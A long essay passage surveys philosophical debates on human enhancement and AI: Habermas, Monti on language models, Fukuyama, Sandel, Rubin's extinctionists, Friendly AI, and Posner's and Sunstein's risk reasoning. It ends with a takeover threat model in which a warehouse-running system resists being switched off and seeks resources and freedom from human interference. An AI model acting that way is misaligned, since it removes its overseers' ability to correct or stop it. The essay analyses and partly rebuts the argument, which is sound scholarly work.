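Habermas mentions intelligent machines in two places but makes no prediction in either. In the opening essay he refers to "adolescent speculations" about future robots with superior artificial intelligence. In the main essay he describes "a strange lot of non-fiction authors" who imagine people improved by chip implants or "ousted by intelligent robots". Some picture tiny robots that circulate in the body and stop it ageing, while others picture autonomous machines compared with which the flesh-and-blood human being is "a model doomed to extinction".

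Habermas leaves open whether these are feverish fantasies or serious forecasts. He cites them "only as examples" of people treating human nature as a means, and so beginning to understand themselves differently. He adds that genetic engineering does not go so far, though he sees analogies. His remarks therefore do not support the claim that robots will wipe out humanity.

In *Ruptured formalism*, a critical essay on the book, Kavoulakos interprets the robots as dramatising a choice between a society that people regulate by moral argument and one that runs as a system. That seems right, but another remark in the passage is more relevant now. Habermas says that such visions, besides fusing the grown with the made, separate what the human mind produces from any living subject. He did not pursue this second point, which has nothing to do with genes, and few people in 2001 had seen a machine write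 a competent paragraph.

### Why go on being moral?

Habermas asks why it would matter if designing children changed the conditions of morality. Complex societies might drop moral rules altogether and coordinate people by other means, such as markets, administration or, one day, biology. He admits that no moral argument can answer this objection, because anyone who says that people *ought* to keep morality has already assumed it. Whether to value morality as a whole is an ethical question about who human beings want to be.

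Habermas says that a life without morality would be unbearable and not worth living. It would lack obligation and guilt, reproach and forgiveness, the liberating effect of respect, the happiness of solidarity, and even the depression that follows a moral failure. He calls this judgement the expression of an impulse and does not claim to have proved it. As historical support, he notes that when religion lost its hold over whole societies, most people went on calling actions right and wrong because they wanted to, rather than becoming cynics, and rebuilt their institutions around human rights.

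People who had lost all sense of guilt and solidarity wouldn't miss them, just as Domin's customers in *R.U.R.* don't ask to have their work back. Habermas half concedes this when he adds "or so we still think today". But he is speaking to people who still have these feelings, and they can reasonably care whether their descendants will have them, as a man who loves music may want his grandchildren to hear some. He observes that hardly anybody argues openly against equal respect, so it is more likely to disappear through practices to which people have become "numbly accustomed". He therefore wants the discussion to take place before the technology arrives.

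### Education, evidence and a fixed human nature

Defenders of liberal eugenics had already compared genetic enhancement with schooling. They asked why parents who may hire tutors, send a child to training camps and even give her growth hormone may not also improve her genes. In his postscript, Habermas considers the hardest version of Vera's case, in which the drilling starts before she can accept or refuse it and has effects she can't reverse. He replies that such training is open to the same criticism as genetic design and so can't justify it.

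The reply is fair, but it changes the distinction Habermas had drawn. A frightening religion learned at three may have effects that no later conversation removes, while doctors may one day be able to undo a genetic change. Habermas accepts that his objection would no longer apply if the grown child could painlessly reverse what her parents had done. So he is really objecting to any one-sided and irreversible decision, by whatever means, about what another person will be like. This principle is more plausible than a ban on designing genes, though it also implies that a good deal of ordinary parenting is wrong.

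Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends Habermas against most of his critics but thinks that his contrast between genetic enhancement and education remains a problem. Habermas could keep the contrast by showing how a biological change irreversibly affects someone's view of herself, but that would need evidence he does not have. Or he could drop it, but then a community could permit enhancement if it came to regard enhancement as part of a good life and expected its children to agree.

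Morar (2015), in *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature*, also complains of a lack of evidence. Morar counts about twenty places where Habermas speaks of a "programmed" child and only one where he defends himself against the charge of assuming that genes determine character. Genes and surroundings together shape what people become, and nobody can neatly separate their effects. Morar also cites some evidence that the feared psychological harm does not follow when families use embryo selection to choose a child's sex for no medical reason. He grants that this does not settle the matter, because those parents chose among embryos and did not alter one, and nobody knows whether a person whose genes had been changed would react differently.

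Habermas had doubts about his own argument. He remarked that people got over Copernicus and Darwin, and asked why they should not also say "so what?" to genetic design. The real test would be to ask genetically designed people once they have grown up. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, but they are still children, and two people are too few to generalise from.

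Wienmeister defends Habermas by arguing that his critics have mistaken the kind of claim he is making. On her reading, he is asking whether people want to become a species whose parents choose their children's genes, which is an ethical question in his sense, rather than predicting what edited genes will do to a personality. Even unedited children would then live knowing that somebody could have edited them. She also discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's worry that, if the technique keeps improving, each designed child will soon be inferior to newer ones.

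This answers the charge that Habermas thinks genes determine how people's lives turn out. The facts still matter, though, because anyone deciding whether to want a world of designed children would like to know whether the children mind having been designed. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) offers a more promising approach. It finds the argument from autonomy worth keeping, but only if the focus moves to how such technologies would change the way whole societies bring up children to become individuals. That is also an empirical question, but one that sociologists could study.

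Other critics accuse Habermas of bringing back a fixed human nature. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton reads him as treating the way human beings are now as the way they ought to be, and Morar objects that biologists know of no set of genes that all human beings and only human beings share. Wienmeister answers convincingly that Habermas names no trait that people must keep. He wants people to continue to get their traits without anyone designing them, and he rejects the idea of a sacred natural order that people must not violate.

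Kavoulakos raises a more damaging objection. Habermas says that species ethics concerns "man", who is everywhere the same, but within two pages he also says that ideas of man are of course plural. If they are plural, the idea of a human being as the free author of a life among equals is a product of history, and many societies have lived by a different one. Aristocrats and slaveholders, for example, did not think that everyone was equal by birth. Habermas would then be defending the self-image of modern democracies as if it belonged to the whole species.

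Habermas could give up the name and keep most of the argument, since people can value equality without believing that everybody always has. But he could no longer claim to speak for all cultures, which was his reason for making an exception to his rule that philosophers should not take positions on what a good life is.

### Can a language model take part?

Habermas holds that a child joins the moral community at birth, when other people begin to treat the child as one of them. Kavoulakos finds this awkward, because a mother and child already interact before birth, while the child doesn't really converse until about the age of two. But Habermas doesn't base membership on fluent speech alone. If being able to argue were enough, a chatbot would have a better claim than a newborn baby. Habermas regards morality as protection for beings with vulnerable bodies, who become persons only through other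 people and whom other people can therefore hurt.

Paolo Monti, a philosopher in Milan, has applied Habermas's ideas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. Habermas himself did not develop a theory of generative AI. *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) starts from his remark that so far only persons who were born, not made, have taken part in social life. Monti extends this remark, which Habermas made about children like Clara, to machines.

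He finds that a language model falls between the usual categories. It learns from the same store of shared meanings that forms human minds, and it writes new text, so he is willing to call it an author. But this does not produce a responsible subject who could later answer for the text. The people who build, use and spread such systems are therefore responsible for it. They have to disclose that a machine wrote it and check its claims.

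Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, works out what is missing. In Habermas's theory, people who speak in order to reach an understanding raise three claims, and others may challenge each of them:

- What they say is true, which they can defend because they live in the world they are describing.
- It is right or appropriate, given the social relations they share with the listener.
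- They mean it, as their later conduct should show.

Suppose a friend says, "I'm sorry, your boss should never have treated you like that." The friend is making claims about what happened, what is right and how they feel, and you can question each of them. Monti argues that when a chatbot produces the same sentence, none of the relations behind these claims exists. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", which deliver a communicative performance without the full competence of a communicative agent. It would help if they could show which sources had influenced an answer, but he thinks they would still not have a life in common with the listener.

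Monti is less persuasive about truth than about the other two claims. A system that can search records, or run a program and read the result, has some means of checking what it asserts. But a chatbot has no part in the listener's life that would let it share a sense of what a boss owes an employee, and it is hard to say what later conduct would show that it had been sorry. Monti also assumes that these systems have no inner states, a question that Risse's survey of theories of mind leaves open for machines in general.

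A machine that cannot take part in discourse can still affect those who do. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, over several months, whether to forgive her brother, and it keeps talking about boundaries and toxic relationships. She may begin to sort her own wishes into those words. Monti argues that language models gradually alter people's access to the language in which they work out what they need and want, and that the influence is not mutual, because the machine does not reconsider its own aims. He sees a risk of domination through "linguistic value capture" if somebody used such systems to spread one moral vocabulary throughout public debate. The term means, roughly, that a community would come to judge by values that others had put into its words.

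By Habermas's test, this resembles Vera's upbringing more than Clara's genes. The words reach the woman as speech, so she can object to them, ask her sister or close the program. But Vera could reassess her training only because she had picked up other ideas of a good life from friends, books and rival teachers. A child who learned to talk about right and wrong mostly from systems with the same vocabulary would have fewer ideas with which to challenge them. Monti presents linguistic domination as a risk, and finding out whether it is happening would require studying how children and voters talk.

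## Fukuyama, Sandel and Rubin on the replacement of human nature, 2002 to 2014

Habermas defended what he called species ethics without naming any trait that people must keep. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama wanted a firmer basis, and in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argues that human rights rest on human nature, so people who alter it may destroy the reason for treating one another as equals. The book is mostly about biotechnology, with a few pages on thinking machines.

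Ten years earlier, Fukuyama had become famous for arguing that liberal democracy had no serious rival left. He thought communists had failed because they expected people to care about all humankind as they care about their relatives. Communists had only crude tools for changing people, such as labour camps, but a government that understood the brain might change people to suit the system. Fukuyama noticed that parents and teachers were already giving Ritalin, a stimulant, to restless children who might have settled down with more interesting lessons. He expected drugs to reshape behaviour well before genetic engineering could.

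### Rights and Factor X

His argument about rights has five steps.

1. Rights come from God, from law and custom, or from human nature. Citizens won't agree about God, and law and custom vary from place to place, so only human nature can support rights that everyone has.
2. If all people deserve equal respect, something worthy of respect must remain once we set aside their race, sex, wealth and talents. Fukuyama calls it Factor X.
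3. Factor X is not a single ability. It consists of moral choice, reason, language, sociability, emotion and consciousness, all working together, and every member of the species inherits the genes needed to develop the whole.
4. Rich parents will be the first to buy genetic improvements, and their children will pass them on. In time people may no longer share one nature.
5. Equal rights would then lose their basis, so governments should allow genetic therapy and restrict enhancement.

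Fukuyama illustrates the fourth step with an image from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that nature had not put saddles on some people's backs and boots and spurs on others. White men had long denied political rights to women and Black Americans on the ground that they lacked the necessary intelligence or character. This was false, and Fukuyama thinks rights spread as people found that out. Genetic engineers could create real differences between people similar to the ones these men had claimed.

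When Fukuyama gave a talk on the book in May 2002, a listener objected that people are already born with very unequal abilities, yet the law can treat them as equals. Fukuyama replied that these inequalities do not sort people into recognisable groups and rarely last, since a tycoon's son may well turn out to be a good-for-nothing. This is a good reply, but it makes Factor X unnecessary, because he fears a hereditary caste here, and people can oppose that without agreeing on what all human beings have in common.

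### Why he thought machines lacked it

In an extract from the book published as *Sorry Our Souls Just Died*, Fukuyama (2002) treats machines that might kill their makers as one of the easier threats. The danger is obvious, so people will protect themselves, as they did by strictly controlling nuclear weapons from the start. Biotechnology worries him more because its harms are subtle and come in the same package as its benefits. But a danger can be obvious and still be profitable, as the robots are in *R.U.R.*

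Fukuyama had a separate reason for thinking that machines would not share human dignity, in a passage that the podcaster Joseph Walker copied into his *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*. He expected computers to come very close to human intelligence. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if people talking to it can't tell it from a human, but Fukuyama rejected the test because it covers only outward behaviour. He thought a machine that passed would obviously have no awareness of what it was doing. Above all, it would have no emotions, which he considered at least as important to dignity as reason. In his view, someone without fear, hope or desire would have no purposes and value nothing.

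The weak step in Fukuyama's argument is from "nobody can explain how a machine could come to feel" to "it is very unlikely to happen". If, as he says, nobody understands what emotions are or why they evolved, then nobody is well placed to say what else could have them. Butler's scholar had made a similar point about consciousness. Fukuyama himself called the question open in a later interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*.

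He also feared that a conscious machine would prove that human beings are only complicated machines, with serious consequences for their dignity. But if people deserve respect for their reasons, attachments and choices, it is hard to see why it would matter what produces them.

### Objections to resting rights on human nature

Daniel Tobey, a Yale law graduate, also wanted to restrict genetic enhancement, but thought Fukuyama had given the wrong reasons. In *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, Tobey complains that Fukuyama's argument is circular. Fukuyama asks what entitles human beings to special respect and answers that it is the human whole, but later admits that no one agrees on a precise list of the characteristics that matter. The lack of a list doesn't defeat the argument by itself, since people use the word "health" sensibly without one. But a vague notion of the human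 whole can't settle borderline cases, and Fukuyama needs Factor X to decide which changes would take people over the border.

Tobey also raises the old objection that what is natural need not be good. People have always fought wars, and nobody infers that war is right. Fukuyama anticipated this objection and replied that people are also naturally inclined to control violence, and can reason about which of their natural ends are more fundamental. Tobey answers that human nature then shows only which societies cannot work. A ruler who ignores how much parents love their children will fail, but many unjust societies have lasted for centuries.

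The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom objects more bluntly in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned", and that people are right to refuse some of them, such as cancer, malaria and dementia. He adds that human nature itself is the source of much murder, torture and racism. Fukuyama's best defence is that good and bad traits depend on each other. Reason magazine quotes him as saying that "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love". That is a sound warning against removing jealousy, but it can't be a general rule, because a gene for suicidal depression, Reason's example in reply, might have no good trait attached to it.

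People also vary too much for Factor X to support equal rights. Fukuyama says that someone with Alzheimer's disease has lost the part of human dignity that would allow them to vote. Elsewhere he says that reason, moral choice and the normal range of emotions belong to "virtually all" human beings and therefore support equality for everyone. Tobey points out that these statements conflict. If rights depend on abilities, people already have unequal rights, even without engineering. If rights belong to everyone born into the species, abilities don't matter, and Fukuyama has only said that human beings have human rights because they are human. Some children are also born with conditions that rule out speech or reasoning, so not every human being inherits the genes for the full set of abilities.

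In the interview, Walker asked Fukuyama about Neanderthals. He thought people would want to protect a Neanderthal mother from having her baby taken away, but doubted that she should vote if her mind had not developed past that of a seven-year-old. This seems sensible, and it means that different rights depend on different abilities, so no single Factor X divides those who have rights from those who have none.

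### Bostrom's posthuman dignity

Bostrom belonged to the transhumanists, who want people to be free to use technology to live longer, think better and control their moods. In 2004 *Foreign Policy* asked Fukuyama and seven others to name the world's most dangerous idea. Fukuyama chose transhumanism and, in an essay of that name, called it "a strange liberation movement". Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied that the charge depends on three assumptions: that there is a human essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it.

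He doubts the first because the human gene pool is always changing, but relies mainly on the other two. If a visitor from space were conscious and could tell right from wrong, nobody should deny her moral standing because she lacked a human essence. Fukuyama could broaden the essence to mean the capacity for moral choice, which would include the visitor. But enhanced people would also have that capacity, since a better memory or a longer life doesn't remove it.

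In the 2005 paper, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different amounts. He argues that posthumans, whose abilities would far exceed those of any present human, could have dignity in both senses, and that respecting them would not leave less respect for anyone else. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white without taking it from anyone else. He hopes they will extend it to whoever needs it, "flesh or silicon".

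This answers the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade people, but not the fear of what posthumans might do to everyone else. Bostrom argues that laws already hold together societies of very unequal members. For example, the tallest nine-tenths of people could gang up and kill the shortest tenth, but they don't. However, tall people have short children and friends, and being tall gives nobody much power over others, so we can learn little from this comparison about beings who outclass people as people outclass cattle. Bostrom partly accepts this. He says that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, must first make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it. In 2005 he still called the prospect science fiction.

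### Sandel on gifts and two kinds of parental love

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, instead looked for the wrong in genetic enhancement in what it does to the people who choose it. In *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay he expanded into a book in 2007, Sandel (2004) writes about designed children, growth hormone and athletes on drugs, but does not discuss AI.

Sandel first sets aside the usual objections to enhancement. The safety objection would no longer apply if doctors made enhancement safe. Some athletes have always had better genes than others, so genetic inequality is not unique to enhancement. Habermas feared that designed children might be less free, but nobody chooses their own genes, and a worry about children can't explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. Sandel's test case is a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm so that couples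 could choose their next child's sex, but only if they wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of. No embryo died and most customers chose girls, so anyone still troubled by the practice needs another reason to object.

Sandel's reason is what he calls the giftedness of life. People who appreciate it recognise that their talents are not wholly their own doing, and that not everything in the world is theirs to use as they like. He admits this is partly a religious feeling but thinks people without religion can share it. Parents have a special chance to learn it, because they choose their friends and spouses but not their children. He calls this lesson "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William F. May.

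May also distinguishes two kinds of parental love. Accepting love affirms the child as she is, while transforming love seeks what is good for her and makes parents insist on spelling and swimming lessons. Each needs the other, because parents who only accept a child slide into neglecting her, and parents who only try to transform her badger her and end by rejecting her. Sandel thinks that parents who pick a child's traits have let transforming love dominate, and that even if they never become tyrants, they have lost some of the humility that having a child teaches.

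On this view, Vera, the violinist whose parents drilled her, is hardly better off than Clara, whose parents chose her genes. Sandel agrees with defenders of enhancement that enhancement resembles ambitious child-rearing, but he concludes that much ambitious child-rearing is wrong too. He does not object to medicine, because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish. He even supports research on embryonic stem cells, as Commonweal noted in a review of the book.

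He predicts three changes in moral life if people came to see talents as achievements.

- Humility would go first in families and then in public life, as people grew used to controlling what they once had to accept.
- Responsibility would have no limit. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, but one day might blame him for being too short. Parents would have to answer for every trait they had chosen or failed to choose.
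- Solidarity would weaken. Healthy people share the cost of insurance with sick people partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. In the same way, successful people have reason to share their wealth because their talents came to them by luck. If they thought they had made themselves, they would see the poor as unfit and feel they owed them nothing.

The last prediction is the least secure. A woman whose parents bought her mathematical talent did nothing to earn it. She was lucky in her parents, while an unenhanced mathematician was lucky in her genes, and she owes others just as much. Sandel could reply that she would *feel* she owed less, but he would need evidence for that, and rich heirs have long felt they deserved their advantages without being genetically enhanced. Governments can also require everyone to join the same insurance scheme, whatever people know about their own health.

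Sandel's idea of giftedness is hard to accept without religion, because a gift normally comes from someone who means well. A reader without religion can thank only chance, which also causes cystic fibrosis. Bostrom remarks that Mother Nature, if she were a real parent, would be in jail for child abuse and murder. Sandel avoids this problem by allowing doctors to heal, but he must then distinguish healing from improving. That distinction is hard to maintain in his own example, in which American regulators had just approved growth hormone for healthy children whose only complaint was that they would be very short.

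Applying this argument to AI requires several more premises. The argument would have to be about users, since a program is not a child and nobody thinks programmers should accept a program as it comes. It would need to show that people who spend their days with companions and assistants built to please them become less patient with children, colleagues and neighbours. This is possible, and it leads into the later dispute about love for machines, but Sandel offers no evidence for it. The point about solidarity could even work in reverse, because if machines outdid gifted people at their own work, those people might see more clearly that their earlier success had been luck.

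Sandel's insurance example needs the least change to apply to artificial intelligence. He imagines a genetic test so accurate that people sure of long and healthy lives leave the insurance pool, and premiums soar for everyone else. A computer that predicted illness well enough from medical records would have the same effect, even if nobody were enhanced.

### Rubin on people who want successors

The political scientist Charles Rubin wrote about people who wanted to get rid of human beings, an aim that neither Fukuyama nor Sandel attributed to the users of biotechnology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, which appeared in the first issue of The New Atlantis in 2003, he calls them extinctionists. His main examples are Hans Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, who invented reading machines for the blind. Moravec looked forward to a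 world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Rubin was most struck that the extinctionists wanted this to happen, and the threat he describes comes first from that wish rather than from an accident.

The wish to replace human nature begins with dissatisfaction with human drives, which Moravec said he resented because they take enormous effort to satisfy and are never satisfied for good. He and Kurzweil thought the brain was a machine that engineers could eventually copy, so a person could leave the failing body and live on as software. Moravec held that a person is a pattern: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." On this view, people who refused would sooner or later lose the competition with machines, though a few might survive in something like a reservation.

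Rubin argues that people would have no reason to want to replace human nature, even if it worked. He doesn't rely on this being impossible, since that would be a bet on the limits of human ingenuity.

1. The extinctionists recommend machine life because it would satisfy human desires, above all the desires to escape illness and death.
2. People have these desires because they have bodies that fall ill and die.
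3. A mind that never forgot anything, ran at enormous speed and could redesign itself would have other desires, and little reason to keep ours.
4. So the person to whom they promised immortality would not be there to enjoy it.
5. Nor can anyone promise that the successors would be kind, since love, curiosity and compassion are human traits too.

Moravec concedes much of this. He writes that in the long run each immortal would have to be replaced piece by piece to keep up with competitors, until nothing remained of the original person's interests. Rubin asks who the "we" in such forecasts could be. Kurzweil expected machines to spend about half their computing power on security, which suggests that their world would not be peaceful.

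The fourth step is the weakest. Rubin compares the machine's relation to its human original with an adult's relation to the baby they once were, whose life they cannot remember. But people don't think a baby dies by growing up. If a person changed gradually enough, it would be hard to say when they ceased to exist. Bostrom adds that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman because of our cities and telephones, and that dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on their origins.

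An extinctionist could also give up on personal survival and say that better beings should inherit the world, much as parents hope their children will surpass them. Rubin replies that we cannot judge a machine's world to be better, any more than our distant lemur-like ancestor could have imagined a good human life. This argument would also prevent him from calling that world worse, but the burden of proof falls on people who propose to give up everything human beings value, with no way back. They need a strong reason, and not knowing whether the result would be better or worse does not give them one. Rubin also rejects the claim that evolution requires this sacrifice, saying that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide.

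In *Eclipse of Man* (2014), Rubin traces the wish to replace human beings back through earlier hopes for progress, from the Marquis de Condorcet in the French Enlightenment to the physicist J. D. Bernal in the 1920s. His earlier essay already describes a progression from Francis Bacon, who wanted science to relieve human suffering, to later enthusiasts who wanted to redesign human beings, and then to the extinctionists, who want to do without them. Rubin objects that a change cannot be progress for people if none of them remain.

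He proposes little. He cites Butler's suggestion that people should act before machines show their full powers, but doubts that limiting computers would work, because they are too useful. He would rather people defended love, courage and charity as goods that only mortal creatures can have. To show how narrow the extinctionists' idea of a good life is, he tells a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and, when God grants his dearest wish, remains a carter in the next world.

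Rubin himself says that businesses, armies and doctors will pay for most of the inventions that extinctionists want, for reasons other than creating successors to humanity. Even if someone persuaded every extinctionist to value human life, engineers with no wish to replace anyone might still build the machines.

### Can engineers make a machine friendly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, wanted engineers to prevent such an accident by building what he called Friendly AI. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people, and his plots depend on loopholes in those laws. Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to restrain a machine that had other goals. He believed its makers should instead give it good goals from the start, so that it would do what people asked, avoid causing them involuntary pain, death or bodily change, and try to prevent such harm.

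Keiper and Schulman (2011) deny that engineers can do this in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a response in The New Atlantis to a later essay by Rubin. They imagine a child asking a robot babysitter for ice cream. Ice cream causes no involuntary pain, so the answer seems to be yes. But too much or too little fat is bad for children, and the child may not have eaten dinner or may be very sad. If he wants to climb a tree, he risks a broken arm, yet children need to take some risks. In another case, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and can stop him only by firing first. Somebody dies either way, and the right choice may change if the gunman is a police officer.

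Keiper and Schulman say that a faster computer could predict outcomes better but could not determine how much each outcome matters. Philosophers have argued about how to weigh outcomes for more than two thousand years without agreeing. To guarantee that a robot always acts well, its makers would first have to solve all of ethics, and Keiper and Schulman think moral reasoning can never be finished.

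Their argument works against a guarantee that a machine will behave well. It is much weaker against the claim that a machine could behave about as well as a decent person, since teenagers look after children without having solved ethics. But a teenager's mistake affects one child, while a machine with power over everyone could do vastly more damage at the same error rate, so behaving about as well as a decent person might not be good enough. The argument is more a reason not to give a machine that much power than a reason to stop trying to make machines behave better.

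Keiper and Schulman also argue that a being without longings could not sympathise with anyone. They quote Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, because only they must keep renewing themselves to stay alive. They conclude that a being whose longings are not very like ours "cannot be our friend". That may be true of friendship, but it is doubtful that a being must have longings like ours to be safe. People are most like one another in their longings, which include longings for power and revenge.

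Even a machine that looked after people well would worry them. They mention the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2011 proposal for an "AI Nanny" that would know better than people what is good for them, and doubt that individual liberty would mean much under its care. They imagine that people with nothing left to do might take up painting and philosophy, as Domin hoped in *R.U.R.*, or become so absorbed in entertainment that they lose interest in politics, work and one another.

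## Arguments from probability and expected loss, 2004 to 2026

Rubin, Keiper and Schulman argued about whether machines could be good successors or guardians, and did not try to estimate how likely a disaster was. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago who had spent much of his career applying economics to law, had already argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should quantify the risks of the worst disasters, even if only roughly.

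### Posner's arithmetic

The method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) supposes that a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 comes once a century and kills 250,000 people. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, so a government can compare the value of 2,500 lives with the yearly cost of protection. Sirens and lessons on why a suddenly receding sea is dangerous are probably worth the money, but moving everyone inland mostly isn't.

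Arguments about extinction need more assumptions. Posner's example is a particle accelerator on Long Island that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people had wondered whether a collision might create a particle that would convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole earth, into a dense ball about a hundred metres across. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) sets out the calculation.

1. About six billion people were alive. Posner doubled this as a crude allowance for future generations, which makes 12 billion lives.
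2. He valued each life at $50,000, so extinction would cost $600 trillion.
3. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the chance was one in ten million a year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year.
4. Over the accelerator's ten-year life, this comes to about $500 million in present value.
5. Building and running the accelerator cost $1.7 billion, so its full cost was $2.2 billion. Posner put the benefits at $2.1 billion and concluded that it should close, at least for a time.

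Posner can fairly be accused of making up the numbers in this case. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, notes that a team at the European laboratory CERN had put the chance of an accelerator disaster at no more than one in 500 million a year. At that probability, the expected loss over ten years is only about $10 million, and the accelerator should run. The result depends just as much on the value assigned to a life. Studies of what people in rich countries pay to avoid danger usually put it at several million dollars. Posner cut this about a hundredfold for very small risks, and Parson finds none of his reasons for doing so "remotely persuasive".

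The method also had the odd result that, by Posner's own figures, a plague killing 100 million Americans would be worse than the end of the human race. According to Reason, he told an audience in Washington that such a plague would cost $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for suffering.

Bad estimates matter less when the expected loss is far larger than the amount being spent on the risk. Posner also considered an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a chance of one in 250,000 a year. At $2 million a life, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, while the United States was spending $3.9 million a year on cataloguing asteroids. A reader who thought Posner had overstated the loss a hundredfold could still conclude that the government was spending too little.

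Posner made no such calculation for intelligent machines. Stone reports that Posner compared robots to genetically modified salmon, which might escape and drive out the wild ones. Posner also observed that chess is modelled on war, and thought that robots several generations from now might defeat any nation and enslave or destroy humanity. He saw software, not hardware, as the obstacle, though Stone suspected that he overestimated it. According to Parson, Posner set this danger aside because it would take decades of scientific advances to become real.

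That was a reasonable excuse in 2004, but more than two decades of advances have followed. If extinction would cost $600 trillion and the chance were one in a thousand a year, the expected loss would be $600 billion a year. A government still couldn't decide what to spend from that figure alone. Parson points out that if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, governments also can't assess disasters one at a time, because averting one changes how much it is worth paying to avert the next.

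### When to plan for the worst case

Posner's method needs a probability, and perhaps nobody has one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can work out the chances, and uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each is. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, thinks there is no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% (Sunstein 2024, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*).

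People in this position may be drawn to maximin, a rule that compares options only by their worst outcomes and is related to Jonas's rule of fear. Sunstein illustrates maximin with two pairs of options, the second from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 10 | −5 | Yes |
| Bold option | 15 | −6 | No |
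| Gardiner's plan A | You receive $100 | Somebody shoots you | No |
| Gardiner's plan B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist | Yes |

Most people would agree with maximin about Gardiner's plans, at least if they knew nothing about the chances. Maximin is harder to accept for the numbered options, where the cautious choice gives up five points of possible gain to avoid one point of possible loss. That looks foolish unless losing that one point is a matter of life and death.

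The political philosopher John Rawls had said when the rule makes sense, and Sunstein builds on his three conditions:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities, or has very little confidence in them.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that the chooser can hardly accept.

Sunstein's emphasis has changed. In *Laws of Fear* he called maximin appealing under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. In the abstract of *Maximin* (2019), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but attractive under any of four conditions: the worst case is very bad and fairly likely; the worst case is unlikely but so bad that the expected loss is still large; very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones; or nobody can assign probabilities. When the worst case is likely enough or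 bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends precaution, so maximin adds little. It matters most when probabilities are missing, but then it is harder to defend if precaution is very expensive.

AI fits two of Rawls's conditions quite well but fails the third, because people do care about the gains they would give up. Sunstein says a government that eliminated every worst case from AI would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what exactly people lose by ruling it out. Neither question requires a probability. But anyone who thinks AI could either cure most diseases or kill everyone will answer "a great deal" to both, and will still have to choose between keeping the gains and ruling out the worst case.

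Some economists deny this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought people could be treated as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, which their choices reveal. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers don't show that they know the odds. He concedes, though, that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a chance is between 1% and 5%, and a range may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it.

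Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argued similarly for rough calculations in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He accepted that the probabilities of extinction, including through AI, may be unknowable in the usual sense. But he thought that if people gave up cost-benefit analysis, they would lose a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss.

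### Why a capable machine might take control

The best-known argument that this danger is more than merely possible starts from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Nick Bostrom had written about superintelligence since the 1990s. *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the subject, relies on two claims.

One argument that AI threatens humanity rests on two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine that understood morality perfectly might not care about it. The second is that power is useful for most goals. For example, a company might tell a very capable system to run its warehouses as cheaply as possible. The system can't do so if somebody switches it off, and it could do better with more money, more computers and less human interference. It could therefore resist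 control without hating anyone or wanting to survive for its own sake.

If such a system were also much better than people at planning and persuasion, they might not be able to take back what it had taken. The two claims do not establish this conclusion by themselves. Intelligence could go with any goal, but this does not show that engineers are likely to produce a system with a bad one, since they train systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful. Power is also most useful for goals that are large and have no end. A system whose only goal is to finish a stocktake by Friday would gain little from more power.

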